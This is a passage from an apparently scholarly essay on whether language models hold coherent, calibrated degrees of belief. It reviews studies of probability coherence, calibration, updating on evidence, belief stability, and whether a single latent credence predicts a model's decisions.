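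Jev outperformed the first-token method even on pairs where both systems gave the statement similar probabilities. The average distance on those pairs was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, so confidence alone does not explain Jev's lead. Jev's violations were concentrated where it was uncertain, while Qwen's were about as large where it was confident as where it was uncertain. Qwen sometimes gave a label a probability near zero and still gave a low probability to the statement that the label did not apply.

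These results are easier to interpret as evidence about measurement methods than about Qwen's beliefs. The two methods err in opposite directions on the same model and questions, so Li and colleagues also conclude that at least part of the incoherence must come from how they obtained the numbers. Some of the apparent bad logic may also be sensitivity to wording. They did not test rewordings with the same logical form, and Jev's probabilities for "not this label" and "one of the other two" differed by 0.060 on average. The study covers one language model with its reasoning mode off, and Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary probabilities.

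Some of the incoherence is also a calibration error. Exactly one of three labels is right, so the average probability of a label should be 1/3, but Jev's was 0.380. We can detect this excess without knowing any right answers. A calibration test of Jev's multiple-choice probabilities would not detect it, because those always add up to 1. But Li and colleagues point out that a program could pass all their coherence checks trivially, by giving 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation, whatever the item.

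Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found much better agreement using probes. They estimated the probabilities of single statements and of conditionals such as "Given x, P" in 12 models. In a typical pair, the probabilities needed an adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject, to become coherent under a logic with three values (true, false and neither). This result is encouraging for a mentalist, but it is not directly comparable with the figures for Jev and Qwen because it concerns conditionals instead of negations. The researchers trained the probes on labelled statements and then calibrated them, so, as with temperature scaling, some of the coherence may come from the correction rather than the model.

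### Does better calibration bring coherence?

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability axioms unchanged, though its detailed results are more mixed. The researchers measured a model's confidence in an answer as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning, and compared the model's confidence across related questions.

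Some questions had two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" The researchers multiplied a model's confidence in the right answer to the first step by its confidence in the second step, given that answer, and compared the product with its confidence in the whole question. When they told Llama-3-8B to think step by step, its root-mean-square calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212, and the average difference between the product and its confidence in the whole question fell from 0.244 to 0.144. But rephrasing a question changed the model's confidence almost as much as before (0.488, compared with 0.498).

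Further training gave a clearer example of better calibration without better coherence. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had trained on human preferences. Nvidia's version had a lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its mismatch on two-step questions was 15% larger. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). These comparisons used only 200 questions per task.

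The two-step test is also stricter than the probability axioms. Suppose a model is undecided between two directors and knows that both were born in Denver. It can coherently be certain that the answer is Denver, although its confidence in the right director is only 0.5. The product is then 0.5, and the test shows a large error.

A similar problem affects the paper's most striking figure. In 31% of cases, its main model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone. The researchers call this a violation because the second step should be easier. But a model might wrongly believe that Martin Scorsese directed *Fight Club* and be sure where Scorsese was born. It would then be confident when asked where the film's director was born. If it were told that the director was David Fincher, whose birthplace it doesn't know, its confidence would fall, as it should. The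 31% therefore includes ordinary false beliefs as well as incoherence. (Both objections are inferences from the design of the test.) The effect of rephrasing is better evidence of incoherence, since a credence should not depend on how the question is worded.

### How credences respond to evidence and challenge

Credences should also respond sensibly to new evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) separate the requirement that credences follow the rules of probability, including when they are updated, from the requirement that they match frequencies. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, by adding different kinds of passages to questions and recording the models' stated confidence.

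When GPT-3.5 answered trivia questions without a passage, it stated an average confidence of 0.827 and was right 84.6% of the time, with an ECE of 0.035. A passage that supported the right answer raised its average confidence to 0.922. An irrelevant passage lowered its confidence to 0.690 and its accuracy to 69.8%, though it should have made no difference.

Whether the fall was a mistake depends on what the confidence is about. A passage about something else is no reason to change one's mind about who directed a film. But it did make the model's answers worse, so lower confidence in "my answer is right" was appropriate. The averages match closely before and after, although the ECE rose to 0.125, which means that the match was worse at particular levels of confidence. Results like these make it hard to read a stated confidence in an answer as a credence in the fact itself. (This interpretation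 is an inference.)

A calibration test treats two beliefs with the same probability alike, but they can also differ in how stable they are. Dies and colleagues call a belief stable if the model keeps it when considering it alongside other claims that the model does not reject. They measure stability as the share of those claims under which the belief's probability stays above a threshold. In their illustration, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the belief about Norway less stable.

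A belief's probability typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, repeated challenges in conversation moved less stable beliefs more than stabler ones with similar probabilities.

### One number behind many choices

If credences guide action, the same number should help to explain many different choices, as it did for the most capable models in the experiment by Smolin and Wilder. Of their 16 prompts per case, one asked for a numerical probability, two asked for one of five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision. They assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z and that the probability of choosing to act rises with it:

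logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z), with β above zero

Here logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The constants α and β can differ between prompts. To give z a scale, the researchers assumed that the numerical probabilities a model states vary around z. They fitted the constants on some cases, then predicted a model's decisions on new cases from its probability answers, and vice versa.

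For the most capable of the nine models, the hidden number z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The fitted rule also remained accurate for these models on a kind of decision, or a whole task, left out of the fitting. Its accuracy fell much more for the weaker models.

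Smolin and Wilder mention contrary findings, citing a 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues, among others, for the claim that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. They reply that people show the same inconsistencies, so it is more useful to ask how much of the behaviour one number can predict. Their results suggest that the inconsistency is much smaller in the strongest models, at least for one-off yes/no decisions.

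They also use a condition from Yamin and colleagues (2026). If a model acts on its belief, its decision should add no information about the truth beyond what the belief provides. For example, suppose two groups of patients have the same z, but the group the model chooses to screen has kidney disease more often. The model must have used information that z leaves out. By Smolin and Wilder's measure, this leftover information was small for capable models, below 5% on average relative to how common the event was. The check uses the true outcomes but does not test calibration, because it compares cases with the same z and does not compare z with a frequency.

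A single probability per case may still be too simple for models that reason before they answer. In one experiment, two models wrote several lines of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. A credence may therefore belong to a model together with a particular line of reasoning, in which case a calibration score that combines many runs doesn't exactly describe any single run.

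The weaker models raise a more basic problem. Their choices followed a shared degree of belief to some extent, but the point at which they acted depended on the wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented in another way. Suppose a model states a 40% chance of kidney disease. Told to screen if the chance is at least 33%, it screens the patient. Offered an equivalent bet, it declines, because it accepts such bets only when its stated chance is above 50%. It might still rank all patients in the same order in both situations. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities. (Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, and say that it may not be productive to view early language models as having beliefs.)

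This counts against requiring any kind of calibration for having degrees of belief. All five notions of calibration compare a number with a frequency. If a model's choices reveal an order but no consistent scale, we can test the numbers it states, but its underlying belief has no number to compare with a frequency. The order still lets us say that the model is more confident of one thing than another. To say that it is 40% sure, we need a scale, and a consistent pattern of choices can supply one whether or not 40% of such patients have the disease.
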